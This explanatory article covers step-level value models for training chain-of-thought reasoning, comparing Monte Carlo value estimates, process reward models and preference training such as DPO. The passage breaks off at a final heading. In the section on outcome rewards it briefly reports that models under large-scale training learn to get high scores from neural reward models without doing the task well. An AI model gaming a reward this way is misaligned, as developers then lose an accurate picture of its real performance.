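# Step-level value models for chain-of-thought reasoning, and how direct value optimisation compares with preference training

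## What does a value model estimate?

When developers train a language model to reason, a value model is a neural network that estimates the chance that the language model will reach the right answer from a partly written solution. The change in this chance after a line of reasoning is added estimates how much that line helped or hurt. Direct value optimisation (DVO), a training method from 2025, adjusts a language model to fit these changes. Preference training, an older approach, uses comparisons between better and worse solutions.

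*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) uses "chain of thought" to mean a series of intermediate steps in natural language that leads to a final answer. In one example, a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. A language model that had seen a sample question with only its answer replied 27. When the sample also showed the working, the model wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, which is correct.

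Developers can improve such reasoning by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and training makes the text of successful attempts more likely. This requires a score for each attempt. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) used fixed rules to check the final answer to a mathematics problem against the known one. A second reward covered the format of the response, and nothing constrained the content of the reasoning. A score given only at the end is called an outcome reward, and is usually 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. It takes little compute and is harder to exploit than a neural network that judges the reasoning. DeepSeek-AI avoided such networks because it had observed that models in large-scale training find ways to get high scores from them without doing the task well.

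The drawback of an outcome reward is that it gives a whole solution a single score, however long the solution is. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of the field, puts a typical solution at about 500 tokens (words or fragments of words) for a grade-school problem and at 10,000 to more than 30,000 for hard competition mathematics. A score of 0 could mean that the solution went wrong in the first line or that it was sound until a slip in the last. Both kinds are common. When Wei and colleagues read 50 wrong answers from one model, they judged 46% of the chains almost correct apart from minor mistakes, while the other 54% had major errors of understanding or coherence. Credit assignment is the problem of working out which steps contributed to the final success or failure.

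### Reasoning as a sequence of decisions

To state that problem exactly, researchers borrow the vocabulary of reinforcement learning. The language model in training is the policy, a rule that gives a probability to each possible next piece of text. The state $s_t$ is the question plus everything the policy has written so far. The action $a_t$ is the next piece of text, and the next state follows by appending it:

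$$s_{t+1} = s_t \circ a_t$$

The only randomness comes from the policy's choice of what to write. Once a language model writes a line, the result is always the old text plus that line, whereas the same push from a robot can leave a box in different places.

An action can be a single token or a whole step, meaning a short, coherent piece of reasoning. The experimenter chooses where each step ends. *Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) splits solutions at line breaks. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) splits them at blank lines, then merges neighbouring blocks until every step has at least 400 tokens. A step that long can contain both a good idea and a mistake, and a step-level value measures only their combined effect.

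Three quantities follow. Write $R$ for the outcome reward and $\pi$ for the policy. The value of a state is the average outcome reward if $\pi$ finishes the solution from there:

$$V^\pi(s_t) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[R \mid s_t]$$

The action value is the same average once the policy has taken a particular next step:

$$Q^\pi(s_t, a_t) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[R \mid s_t, a_t]$$

The advantage, written $A^\pi(s_t, a_t)$, is the action value minus the value of the state, and measures how much better the step is than the policy's average choice at that point.

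In written reasoning, the advantage of a step is the change in value it produces. Step $a_t$ leads to exactly one next state and brings no intermediate reward, so its action value equals the value of that next state. The advantage is therefore $V^\pi(s_{t+1}) - V^\pi(s_t)$. For the last action, the observed outcome $R$ replaces $V^\pi(s_{t+1})$.

When the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, $V^\pi(s_t)$ is the probability that the policy finishes correctly from $s_t$, because the average of a quantity that is 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise is $p$. If the reward gave partial credit, the value would still be an average, but not the probability of finishing correctly.

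Setlur and colleagues argue that the advantage is a better measure of a step than the action value, because the action value also depends on how likely success was before the step. In their example, a search procedure compares steps from two different partial solutions. One step lowers the chance of success by 0.05 from a strong position, and the other raises it by 0.20 from a weak one. The first step still has the higher action value, so ranking by action value keeps the harmful step and drops the useful one.

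### A worked example

Suppose a policy has to solve $\sqrt{x+6} = x$, whose only solution is $x = 3$. Before it writes anything, it has a 0.60 chance of getting the problem right. The values in this example are invented.

| Step | What the policy writes | Value after the step | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (nothing yet) | 0.60 | |
| 1 | Squares both sides: $x + 6 = x^2$ | 0.80 | +0.20 |
| 2 | Divides by $x$: $1 + 6/x = x$ | 0.75 | −0.05 |
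| 3 | Clears the fraction and collects terms: $x^2 + x - 6 = 0$ | 0.10 | −0.65 |
| 4 | Factorises: $(x+3)(x-2) = 0$ | 0.05 | −0.05 |

Step 3 contains a sign error; the equation should be $x^2 - x - 6 = 0$. The policy then rejects −3, because a square root cannot be negative, and answers 2. The outcome reward is 0.

The four changes add up to −0.55, the final value minus the first (0.05 − 0.60), because the intermediate values cancel. Writing the wrong answer removes the last 0.05 and brings the total to −0.60, which is the outcome minus the starting value. The changes in value therefore divide a fixed total among the steps, and in this solution step 3 gets nearly all the blame.

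Several popular methods give every token in an answer the same credit, which is the answer's reward minus the average reward over several attempts at the same problem. Here the average is about 0.60 and this solution's reward is 0, so each step would receive about −0.60 before any rescaling. Training would then discourage the policy from squaring both sides, the step that had most raised its chance of success, as strongly as from making the sign error.

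Uniform credit nevertheless works better than the example suggests, because its mistakes tend to cancel. Step 1 also appears in correct solutions, where it receives 1 − 0.60 = +0.40. Attempts that include step 1 succeed 80% of the time, so over many fresh attempts the step's average credit is 0.8 × 0.40 − 0.2 × 0.60 = +0.20, exactly its advantage. Uniform credit does add noise, but more samples reduce it. In *VinePPO*, Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) observe that methods which treat all tokens equally often perform strongly, which they call a challenge to the classical view that accurate credit assignment matters. The case for value models therefore depends on whether good step values can reduce the noise with less compute than the extra samples would take.

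Measured values suggest that crediting steps individually could help. Kazemnejad and colleagues estimated how much each step in solutions to competition problems changed the chance of success, and most steps made little or no difference. A few steps make a large difference. In *TPPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) found a change of −0.992 where a solution went from a correct statement to the false claim that "The only solution is x=0", and a change of +0.430 where another solution correctly chose 2 of the remaining 4 items. When the outcome depends on a few steps among hundreds, equal credit goes mostly to text that did not affect it.

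### Reward, value and correctness

People often confuse the reward, value and correctness of a piece of reasoning. The reward measures what the developers want, such as a correct final answer. The value is a forecast of that reward, and it depends on which model finishes the solution. Correctness is whether a step is valid in itself.

The table shows that a step's value doesn't depend only on whether the step is correct. Step 2 is valid algebra, since $x = 0$ is not a solution, but it is awkward and makes later mistakes more likely, so the value falls a little. Step 4 factorises its equation correctly, but the value stays near zero because the equation was already wrong. The value remains above zero at the sign error because the policy sometimes substitutes its answer back, finds that $\sqrt{8}$ is not 2, and corrects the mistake.

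The value of a step depends on which policy completes the solution. If a stronger model that always checked its answer took over after step 3, the value there might be 0.95, and the sign error would barely lower it. Setlur and colleagues, who call the completing policy a prover, point out that a very capable prover succeeds from good and bad steps alike and a very weak one fails from both, so in either case the advantages are close to zero. A model that is good at mathematics may still be poor at predicting another model's success. In *Bringing Value Models Back*, Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5 to predict how often a much smaller model would succeed from its own partial solutions, and found the predictions inaccurate when GPT-5 had not been trained on that model's results. Because values depend on the policy, they also go out of date as training changes it.

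A process reward model scores each reasoning step, and its developers usually intend the score to show whether the step is correct. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), of Alibaba's Qwen team, argue in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* that many such models are in effect value models, because their developers label a step by how often a language model reaches the correct answer when continuing from it. A continuation can reach the right answer from a wrong step, or the wrong answer from a right one. The first case appeared in early work on chain-of-thought reasoning, when Wei and colleagues checked 50 correct answers by hand and found that two had come from faulty reasoning by coincidence.

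Whether to train on values or on the correctness of each step depends on the aim. Setlur and colleagues defend values by arguing that a policy may need trivial, repetitive or even incorrect steps to discover an answer, and that penalising those steps could prevent the discovery. This argument is sound if the goal is correct answers, but weaker if a reader wants to rely on the written reasoning. The two measures can also place the start of a failure at different steps. Subhnil and colleagues note that in long solutions that revise earlier work, a checker of individual steps can flag a different step from the one after which recovery became unlikely.

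### The penalty for leaving the reference model

Training on reward alone has a known failure. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained a language model to continue passages from books in a positive tone, and warned that a policy free to maximise the tone score would produce incoherent text. Their remedy, which they took from earlier work, was to charge the policy for moving away from the model it started as. Most later methods keep a frozen copy of that model, the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and maximise

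$$\mathbb{E}[R(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where $x$ is the question, $y$ the response and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, is the average of $\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$ over the policy's own responses. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as they separate.

If the policy has become twice as likely as the reference model to write a certain step, the log-ratio is log 2, or about 0.69. With $\beta$ = 0.1, the penalty for that step is 0.069, a third of what step 1 gained in the example. DeepSeek-AI set $\beta$ to 0.001, which makes the penalty for one step negligible, and replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 training steps.

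*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty. The penalty keeps the policy near the kind of text on which a learned reward model is accurate, and it preserves variety in the responses. The first reason matters much less when a program checks the answer, since there is no learned reward model whose errors the policy could exploit, but the second still applies.

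The penalty for departing from the reference model divides exactly among the steps, because the log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its steps. The outcome reward, by contrast, arrives only at the end. With the penalty included, a value is no longer just the probability of success, since it also counts departures from the reference model against the policy. The soft value is the value under the best policy when the penalty applies.

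The four training methods that recur in this field use these ingredients differently. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), from *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), trains on answers sampled from the current policy, limits how far each update can move the policy, and normally computes advantages with a critic, a value model that learns alongside the policy. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), also samples new answers but replaces the critic with the average reward of several answers to the same question. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), from Rafailov and colleagues, trains on stored pairs of better and worse responses and needs no separate reward model. *Direct Value Optimization* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2025) introduced DVO, which uses squared error to fit the log-ratio between the policy and the reference model at each step to the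 estimated change in value at that step.

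## How are the values of intermediate steps obtained?

The value of a partial solution is the average result over all the ways the policy could finish it, and there are far too many to list. Researchers either sample some of the endings and count the successes, or train a network to predict the result. Sampling takes a lot of computation every time someone needs a value. Running a trained network takes much less, but its predictions can be consistently wrong.

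### Monte Carlo continuations

A Monte Carlo estimate comes from letting the policy finish the same partial solution several times. If $K$ continuations earn rewards $R_1, \dots, R_K$, the estimate is their average:

$$\hat{V}(s_t) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} R_k$$

Kazemnejad and colleagues built their 2024 method, VinePPO, on this estimate. In each round of training, the policy writes eight solutions to each of 64 problems. Software splits every solution into steps, mostly at line breaks and punctuation. At each split, the policy is given the text up to that point and writes nine new continuations. The estimated advantage of a step is the average reward of the continuations that start after it minus the average reward of those that start before it, and every token in the step is assigned that advantage. VinePPO then updates the policy exactly as PPO does, using the original solutions but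 not the continuations.

The estimate is correct on average for any $K$, but a single estimate can be far off. When the true value is $p$, the standard error is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/K}$, which is largest at $p = 0.5$:

| Continuations | Standard error of one value | Standard error of the change between two values |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 9 | 0.17 | 0.24 |
| 128 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| 256 | 0.03 | 0.04 |

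Training uses the changes in value, so the last column matters more. In the worked example, squaring both sides raised the value from 0.60 to 0.80. With nine continuations at each point, the standard error of that change is 0.21, slightly more than the change. Halving the standard error takes four times as many continuations.

In practice nine continuations do better than this suggests, because the error shrinks to zero as the true value approaches 0 or 1. Kazemnejad and colleagues took the average of 256 continuations as the truth and counted an estimate as accurate if it fell within 0.05 of it. By that standard, 70–90% of VinePPO's estimates were accurate. Nine continuations cannot produce an estimate within 0.05 of 0.5 (the nearest are 4/9 and 5/9), so from most of the states the policy must have almost always succeeded or almost always failed. The remaining errors are unbiased and partly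 cancel over many solutions. Training worked even with one continuation per point, and the trained model's accuracy rose with three and again with nine.

Kazemnejad and colleagues tested two models, with 1.1 and 7 billion parameters, on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and MATH, a set of competition problems. VinePPO was more accurate than PPO, GRPO and a variant of DPO on both, and its lead over PPO was wider on MATH. The PPO and VinePPO runs differed only in how they estimated values, which makes this a clean test of whether better step values help. (PPO's critic was poor at ranking alternative steps.)

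Sampling made each round of VinePPO slower than a round of PPO. On MATH, a round took 380 seconds instead of 80 with the smaller model, and 583 instead of 312 with the larger one. But VinePPO needed far fewer rounds, so it still matched PPO's best accuracy in about a third of the time with the smaller model and two thirds with the larger.

That result depends on short solutions. Kazemnejad and colleagues capped responses at 1,024 tokens. A solution of eight steps needs 72 continuations, each of which could run to tens of thousands of tokens with today's reasoning models. Guo, Xu and colleagues (2025) left VinePPO out of the experiments on long solutions in *Segment Policy Optimization* because they considered it impractical there.

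### Restarting from text

VinePPO relies on a model returning to its earlier state when it is given its own text back, but the stored numbers are not restored exactly. The model caches intermediate results for each token as it generates text. Processing the same text again gives slightly different results, because the order in which the hardware adds numbers depends on what else is in the batch.

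*Re-feeding Is Not Replaying* (Matteson, 2026) measured on GSM8K how re-feeding text, instead of resuming from the saved cache, changes estimates of a token's effect. Matteson took tokens where the model had nearly written something else, and estimated each token's effect by comparing continuations from it with continuations from the runner-up. Each comparison was run three times with the same random seeds, twice from the saved cache (the second time as a control) and once from re-fed text. In the main test, which used four continuations per option, re-feeding changed the sign of the estimate in 33.8% of the cases where any run had found an effect, while repeating the run from the saved cache changed it in 15.1%.

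Most of these changes were between zero and a small effect, and only 3.9% of estimates flipped from helpful to harmful or the reverse. The average shift was −0.011, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The disagreement disappeared when Matteson switched to software that always adds numbers in the same order.

The objection therefore matters little for VinePPO. A value is an average over random continuations, and small numerical differences mostly change which continuations come up, not how often they succeed. The objection matters more for methods that identify individual tokens as decisive. When Matteson selected tokens with an estimated effect of at least 0.5, the selections from saved and re-fed states shared 68% of their combined tokens. Two identical runs shared only 84%, so much of the instability comes from having so few samples. Zhang points out that when a model operates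 other software, neither re-fed text nor a saved cache restores that software's state.

### Segments and shared samples

Guo and colleagues reduce the sampling needed by estimating values at fewer points. Their method places boundaries by counting cutpoints, which are tokens that the policy gave a probability below 0.9. The value before a token is the average of the values after each token the policy might write. If one token is almost certain, the values before and after it are almost equal, so sampling at both points is wasteful. In one of their examples, a model calculating the price of 24 maple trees multiplies by 600, the number of pine trees, instead of 24. The digit 6, where the solution went wrong, was a cutpoint.

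A 1.1-billion-parameter model reached 56.7% on GSM8K with a boundary after every fifth cutpoint and nine continuations at each boundary, against 45.7% with GRPO. Guo and colleagues also restricted updates to the cutpoint tokens, which alone raised GRPO to 53.6%, so not all of the gain came from the segment values. Segment values without the restriction gave 55.0%. The gains from the two changes seem to overlap, since adding segment values to the restriction gained only about three points. Boundaries at every second cutpoint gave slightly better results than at every fifth, and boundaries at every hundredth gave much worse results. On MATH, with a 7-billion-parameter model, the method performed about as well as VinePPO with significantly fewer sampling points.

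For long solutions Guo and colleagues arrange the samples as a tree. The policy writes six different openings of 600 tokens, continues each in six ways for another 600, and finishes each of those in six ways, which makes 216 complete solutions per problem. The value of a finished solution is its reward. The value at any earlier node $n$ is the average over its children $\mathrm{Ch}(n)$:

$$\hat{V}(n) = \frac{1}{|\mathrm{Ch}(n)|}\sum_{n' \in \mathrm{Ch}(n)} \hat{V}(n')$$

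Every branch is also a training example. The precision of the values varies by segment. An opening's value is the average of 36 outcomes, a middle segment's is the average of six, and the last segment's comes from a single outcome. Guo and colleagues justify this by arguing that early parts of a solution are the most uncertain and need the most samples.

A 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model trained this way scored 73.6% on 500 MATH problems with a limit of about 2,000 tokens, compared with 62.0% after GRPO. With a limit of 32,000 tokens, the scores were 84.8% and 84.0%, and the model had scored 83.8% before this training. The training mostly helped the model reach answers sooner, and it solved few more problems at the longer limit.

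Shared trees are useless when all their branches end alike, because then no step looks better than its alternatives. *CATPO* (Singh, Dahiya and Goyal, 2026) tries to make trees usable when every branch fails. The policy criticises its own partial solution and writes up to four corrected continuations, which are added to the tree. Average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks was 37.5%, compared with 35.6% for an ordinary tree method and 32.7% for GRPO. Adding corrected continuations also changes what the averages mean. If eight ordinary continuations fail and two of four corrected ones succeed, the estimated value rises from 0 to 0.17, although the policy on its own never succeeded from that point.

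### Tree search

Monte Carlo tree search selects its samples on purpose. The method became famous through programs that play Go, and it repeats a cycle of four operations. Selection walks down the existing tree from the question, choosing one branch at each node. Expansion adds one or more new steps at the end of that path. Evaluation scores the new position, by finishing the solution or by asking a value network. Backup then adds the score to the running average of every node on the path. A common selection rule picks the step $a$ with the largest

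$$\hat{Q}(s,a) + c\,\pi(a \mid s)\,\frac{\sqrt{N(s)}}{1+N(s,a)}$$

where $N$ counts visits and the constant $c$ sets how strongly the search favours branches it has rarely tried.

The search visits promising branches more often, so its average can differ from the policy's value. Suppose the policy is equally likely to take either of two steps, one of which succeeds 90% of the time and the other 10%. The policy's value is 0.50. If the search spends 80 visits on the better step and 20 on the worse, it backs up an average of 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74, which is the value of a policy that chooses steps in the same proportions as the search. Estimates can also be distorted by chance, because a good step that fails on its first visits may get few more, leaving its estimate too low. Weighting each branch by the policy's probability would bring the 0.74 back to 0.50, but it would not correct the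 low estimate of the neglected step.

A method such as VinePPO needs the value under the current policy, so there the skew is an error. It is less clearly an error when the aim is to improve the policy, because the value under better choices may then be the right target. The soft value is also the value under an improved policy, but the reference model and $\beta$ determine that policy's exact probabilities, and a search's visit counts generally will not match them. This mismatch matters for DVO, which can take its targets from either a tree search or a trained network.

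### Networks trained on outcomes

A network can learn values without any extra continuations. Developers take a language model, replace the layer that predicts the next token with one that outputs a single number, and train it on finished solutions. Every prefix of a solution gets the same target, the final reward $R$. Over a solution with $T$ prefixes, training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t}\left(V_\phi(s_t) - R\right)^2\right]$$

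where $\phi$ stands for the network's parameters. The target looks crude. An excellent first line gets a 0 if the solution later fails. But the prediction with the lowest squared error is the average of the targets, so over many solutions with similar openings the output moves towards the share that succeed. That share is the value under the policy that wrote the solutions. PPO trains its critic this way, and developers can also train such a network in advance on stored solutions.

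Each value then takes one pass through the network, but the network and its training need extra memory, which Kazemnejad and colleagues put at 112 gigabytes for a 7-billion-parameter critic. The scarcity of data is a larger difficulty. A long partial solution almost never occurs twice, so the network has to generalise from solutions to other problems, and Guo and colleagues note that a training run may supply only about eight solutions per problem. Where the network generalises badly, its errors are systematic, so averaging doesn't remove them as it removes sampling noise.

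A developer can combine the two approaches by training a network on Monte Carlo estimates, but then has to decide whether to sample more solutions or more continuations of each. Setlur and colleagues found that with a small sampling budget, it was better to sample many different solutions with few continuations each. With a larger budget, extra continuations helped more, because noise in the labels was then the bigger problem.

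### Human and automatic labels

A process reward model needs labels for individual steps. These classically come from human annotators, whose labels are good but expensive. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman and colleagues hired annotators to judge the individual steps of solutions to MATH problems, and released the judgements as a dataset called PRM800K.

*Math-Shepherd* (2023) replaced the annotators with another model, Llemma-7B, which wrote eight endings from each step in about 440,000 solutions. The label recorded only whether the step could lead to the correct answer. Under the usual rule, which Zhang and colleagues of the Qwen team also followed, a step counts as correct if any of its eight endings reaches the correct answer.

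This rule makes predictable mistakes. From a point with value $p$, at least one of eight endings succeeds with probability $1-(1-p)^8$. The step with the sign error in the worked example has a value of 0.10, so the rule would mark it correct 57% of the time with eight endings and 97% of the time with 32. More sampling makes this particular label worse because it gives the completing model more chances to recover from the mistake. The opposite error happens on hard problems, where the completing model fails even from correct steps. *SCAN* (2025) traces most of the noise in automatic labels to such limits of the completing model.

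Zhang and colleagues compared the sources of labels by training otherwise similar 7-billion-parameter models. In one test, each model chose the best of eight solutions and succeeded if the chosen answer was correct. In the other, ProcessBench, it had to find the first wrong step in a solution or recognise that there was none. The ProcessBench F1 score balances accuracy on flawed and sound solutions.

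| Source of labels | Labelled solutions | Choosing the best of 8 (% correct) | Finding errors (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuations (*Math-Shepherd* data) | 440,000 | 64.3 | 28.9 |
| Continuations (Qwen data) | 860,000 | 65.9 | 40.1 |
| A language model's judgement (Qwen data) | 860,000 | 65.3 | 46.5 |
| Human judgement (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 64.9 | 56.5 |

Human labels worked best for finding errors, despite being the smallest dataset. The gap was widest on hard problems. On olympiad problems, the model trained on Qwen's continuations classified only 41.3% of sound solutions as sound, against 87.3% for the model trained on human labels. This is consistent with the completing model often failing to reach the right answer from good steps. On easy GSM8K problems, the continuation labels did better, scoring 74.0 against 68.2.

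The pattern is different in the column for choosing answers, where the gaps are small, the human labels do slightly worse than Qwen's continuations, and none of the four models beats a majority vote among the eight answers (66.2%). Zhang and colleagues explain that a policy often reaches correct answers through faulty steps, so a scorer that gives those steps low scores gets no credit for it in this test. Many of the "errors" in automatic labels are errors only if the label is meant to show whether a step is correct.

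Two methods partly address the problem of noisy labels. Zhang and colleagues kept only the solutions where the continuations and a judging language model placed the first error at the same step. A model trained on the remaining data, about 40% of the total, found errors about as well as one trained on all of the judge's labels. With 1.5 million solutions, the same method reached an F1 of 73.5, well above the model trained on human labels. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) instead changes the training so that it tolerates noisy labels. With 128,000 samples, it raised the accuracy of choosing among eight answers from 71.5% to 75.9%, nearly the 76.1% of the Qwen model trained on 1.5 million. This test hardly registers faulty steps, so it leaves open whether the scores became better at identifying them.

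Correctness labels may be no better than value estimates for finding correct answers. *Value-Guided Search for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) used a scorer to guide a small DeepSeek model's search through partial solutions. Average accuracy over four tests was 45.7% with a 1.5-billion-parameter value model and 40.2% with Qwen's 7-billion-parameter process reward model. The two scorers were also trained on different data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of predicting value rather than correctness.

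### Whose value?

VinePPO estimates the chances of the policy in training, while *Math-Shepherd*'s labels reflect those of Llemma-7B. Setlur and colleagues argued in 2024 that developers should choose the completing policy deliberately, and that for a bonus on top of the outcome reward it should not be the one in training. In their method the update weights each step by

$$Q^{\pi}(s_t,a_t) + \alpha A^{\mu}(s_t,a_t)$$

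where $\pi$ is the policy in training, $\mu$ is the prover that completes the solutions, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the bonus.

If the prover is the policy itself, the bonus only multiplies the ordinary average update by $1+\alpha$. The advantage $A^{\pi}$ is $Q^{\pi}$ minus $V^{\pi}$, and $V^{\pi}$ is the same for every step the policy might take at that point, so subtracting it leaves the average update unchanged. With a different prover the bonus has an effect, but only because each step is credited with its own change in value and not with later ones. If a step were also credited with all the later bonuses, the bonuses would add up to the outcome minus the prover's value at that point, and the method would reduce to training on outcomes.

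A convenient family of provers is Best-of-$K$, which samples $K$ solutions from the policy and succeeds if any is correct. Its value follows from the policy's own:

$$V^{\mu}(s) = 1 - \left(1 - V^{\pi}(s)\right)^K$$

With $K = 4$, a step that raises the policy's chance of success from 0.05 to 0.10 raises the prover's from 0.19 to 0.34. The prover's gain is about three times the policy's, so progress on hard problems gets more credit. A step that raises the policy's chance from 0.80 to 0.90 barely changes the prover's. In searches with a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, $K = 4$ worked better than $K = 2$ or $K = 32$. By the same formula, the any-of-eight rule for automatic labels gives a single noisy estimate of a Best-of-8 prover's chance of success.

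Guo and colleagues point out that the formula removes the need for a separate prover, since it can convert Monte Carlo values for the policy. They do not discuss the bias this conversion introduces. Because the formula is nonlinear, noise in $V^{\pi}$ no longer cancels, and the converted values are too low on average.

Setlur and colleagues proved a lower bound on how much one update improves the policy. The bound rises when the prover distinguishes more sharply between the policy's possible steps, and falls when the prover's ranking of those steps conflicts with the policy's own. It does not require the prover to be the stronger model. In reinforcement learning with Gemma models of 2 and 9 billion parameters, the bonus improved accuracy by more than 7% over outcome rewards alone and needed about a sixth as many samples to reach the same accuracy. The best prover for both policies was the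 initial 2-billion-parameter model. Each policy surpassed that prover within a few updates and kept improving, even though the prover's values no longer matched the policy's own chances of success.

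## How does preference training treat a chain of reasoning?

To apply preference training to a mathematics problem, a developer samples several solutions, checks their answers, and pairs a correct solution with an incorrect one. DPO then makes the correct solution more likely relative to the incorrect one. The DPO loss contains no step values, but it can be derived from an equation about single steps, and the derivation shows where the step-level terms drop out.

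### From soft values to the DPO loss

Let $\pi^*$ be the best policy under the reference-model penalty and $V^*$ its soft value. At every state, this policy has to divide its probability among the possible next steps. A step brings its immediate reward $r(s_t, a_t)$, if any, plus the soft value of the state it leads to. The best division is

$$\pi^*(a_t \mid s_t) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(s_t,a_t) + V^*(s_{t+1}) - V^*(s_t)}{\beta}\right)$$

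where $V^*(s_t)$ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives the soft Bellman equation:

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)} = r(s_t,a_t) + V^*(s_{t+1}) - V^*(s_t)$$

With an outcome reward, $r$ is zero until the last step. Before then, the best policy makes a step more likely than the reference model does exactly when the step raises the soft value. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning for LLM Multi-Step Reasoning*, also prove the converse, that if a policy and a value function satisfy the equation for every state and step, they must be the best policy and its soft value.

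Soft values can be much higher than ordinary ones. If the reward is 1 or 0 and the reference model finishes correctly from $s$ with probability $p$, the equation gives

$$V^*(s) = \beta \log\left(1 - p + p\,e^{1/\beta}\right)$$

With $\beta = 0.1$, a $p$ of 0.60 gives a soft value of 0.95, and a $p$ of 0.10 gives 0.77, because the best policy can favour the continuations that succeed. A larger $\beta$ penalises this more heavily and brings the soft value down towards $p$.

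The next move is to add up the soft Bellman equation over all $T$ steps of a response $y$ to a question $x$. The intermediate soft values cancel, as the values in the worked example did, and the soft value after the last step is zero, so only the first remains:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)} = R(x,y) - V^*(s_0)$$

This line replaces $T$ conditions, one for each step, with a single condition on their total, so step-level information is lost. A policy can meet the condition on the total while violating all $T$ step conditions. Wang and colleagues argue that DPO loses credit assignment here.

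The left side equals $\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$, so the equation expresses the reward of a response through its probability. To use it with comparisons, DPO adds the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that someone prefers response $y_w$ to response $y_l$ depends on the difference in reward:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l) = \sigma\big(R(x,y_w) - R(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

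Both responses start from the same question, so $V^*(s_0)$ cancels as well. Let $r_\theta(y)$ be the left side of the summed equation when the policy in training, $\pi_\theta$, takes the place of $\pi^*$. Maximising the probability of the recorded preferences then gives the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(y_w) - r_\theta(y_l)\big)$$

In 2023 Rafailov and colleagues reached the same loss without any steps, by treating the whole response as one action.

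The Bradley–Terry model suits human judges, who sometimes disagree, better than it suits checked answers. For rewards of 1 and 0, it predicts that the correct response wins 73% of the time. When a program labels the pairs, the correct response always wins, and the loss keeps falling as the gap between the two log-ratios grows past the true difference of 1. Wang and colleagues also object that pairs use data inefficiently when the reward is available directly. A question whose sampled solutions are all correct or all wrong provides no pair.

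### One pair in numbers

We can pair the wrong solution to $\sqrt{x+6} = x$ from the worked example with a correct solution whose log-ratios, multiplied by $\beta$, add up to +0.40. The table gives the wrong solution's log-ratios, also multiplied by $\beta$, under two imaginary policies.

| Step in the wrong solution | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Squares both sides | +0.10 | −0.60 |
| Divides by $x$ | −0.05 | 0.00 |
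| Makes the sign error | −0.60 | 0.00 |
| Factorises and answers 2 | −0.05 | 0.00 |
| Sum | −0.60 | −0.60 |

Policy A has become less likely to make the sign error, while Policy B has become less likely to square both sides, which was the most useful step. The DPO loss is the same for both, $-\log \sigma(0.40 + 0.60) = 0.31$. The next update also treats them the same, since it lowers the log-probability of all four steps with the same weight, $\beta\,\sigma(-1.00)$, or about $0.27\beta$. This weight is larger for pairs that the policy ranks wrongly, and Rafailov and colleagues found that the model's output could degenerate without the weighting.

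If the two solutions begin with the same words, the shared opening contributes the same log-ratio to both sums, so it cancels and receives no gradient from DPO. DPO therefore penalises useful steps in the rejected solution only when they come after the solutions diverge. Over many pairs, DPO pushes steps that are common in both correct and incorrect solutions up about as often as down, just as the errors of uniform credit tend to cancel in online training.

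### Can log-ratios serve as credit?

Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) take a more favourable view of DPO in *From r to Q*. A language model gives every token a log-ratio, even if the loss doesn't refer to single tokens. By the soft Bellman equation, these log-ratios are the advantages of an optimal policy for some reward. The model's raw scores for the next token can also be read as action values, up to a constant at each state.

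They prove that for any reward on tokens, there is a policy whose log-ratios produce the same preferences between complete responses. The theorem assumes that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, that both responses start from the same question and run to the end, and that writing a token leads to exactly one next state. It does not guarantee that training assigns credit correctly. Rafailov and colleagues write that the training data determine how close the learned advantages come to those of the true reward.

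With unlimited data, the information lost in the sum could be recovered. A policy's probability for a step is the total probability of all responses that continue with that step, divided by the total for all responses that share the earlier steps. A policy that gave every possible response the right probability would therefore give every step the right probability too. With only a few responses per question, how credit is divided among the steps depends on how the network generalises, and policies A and B fit the pair equally well.

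The 2024 paper's direct evidence that DPO assigns useful credit is a set of examples. Rafailov and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model with DPO on summaries of Reddit posts. They then took a correct summary of a post about a job interview and changed the offer from 38k to 250k and the position from entry-level to management. The log-ratios changed at the altered words and barely changed elsewhere. This is encouraging, but these errors contradict a text in the model's prompt, which makes them easier to spot than a wrong step in a derivation. The researchers call for a larger study.

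### Implicit process rewards
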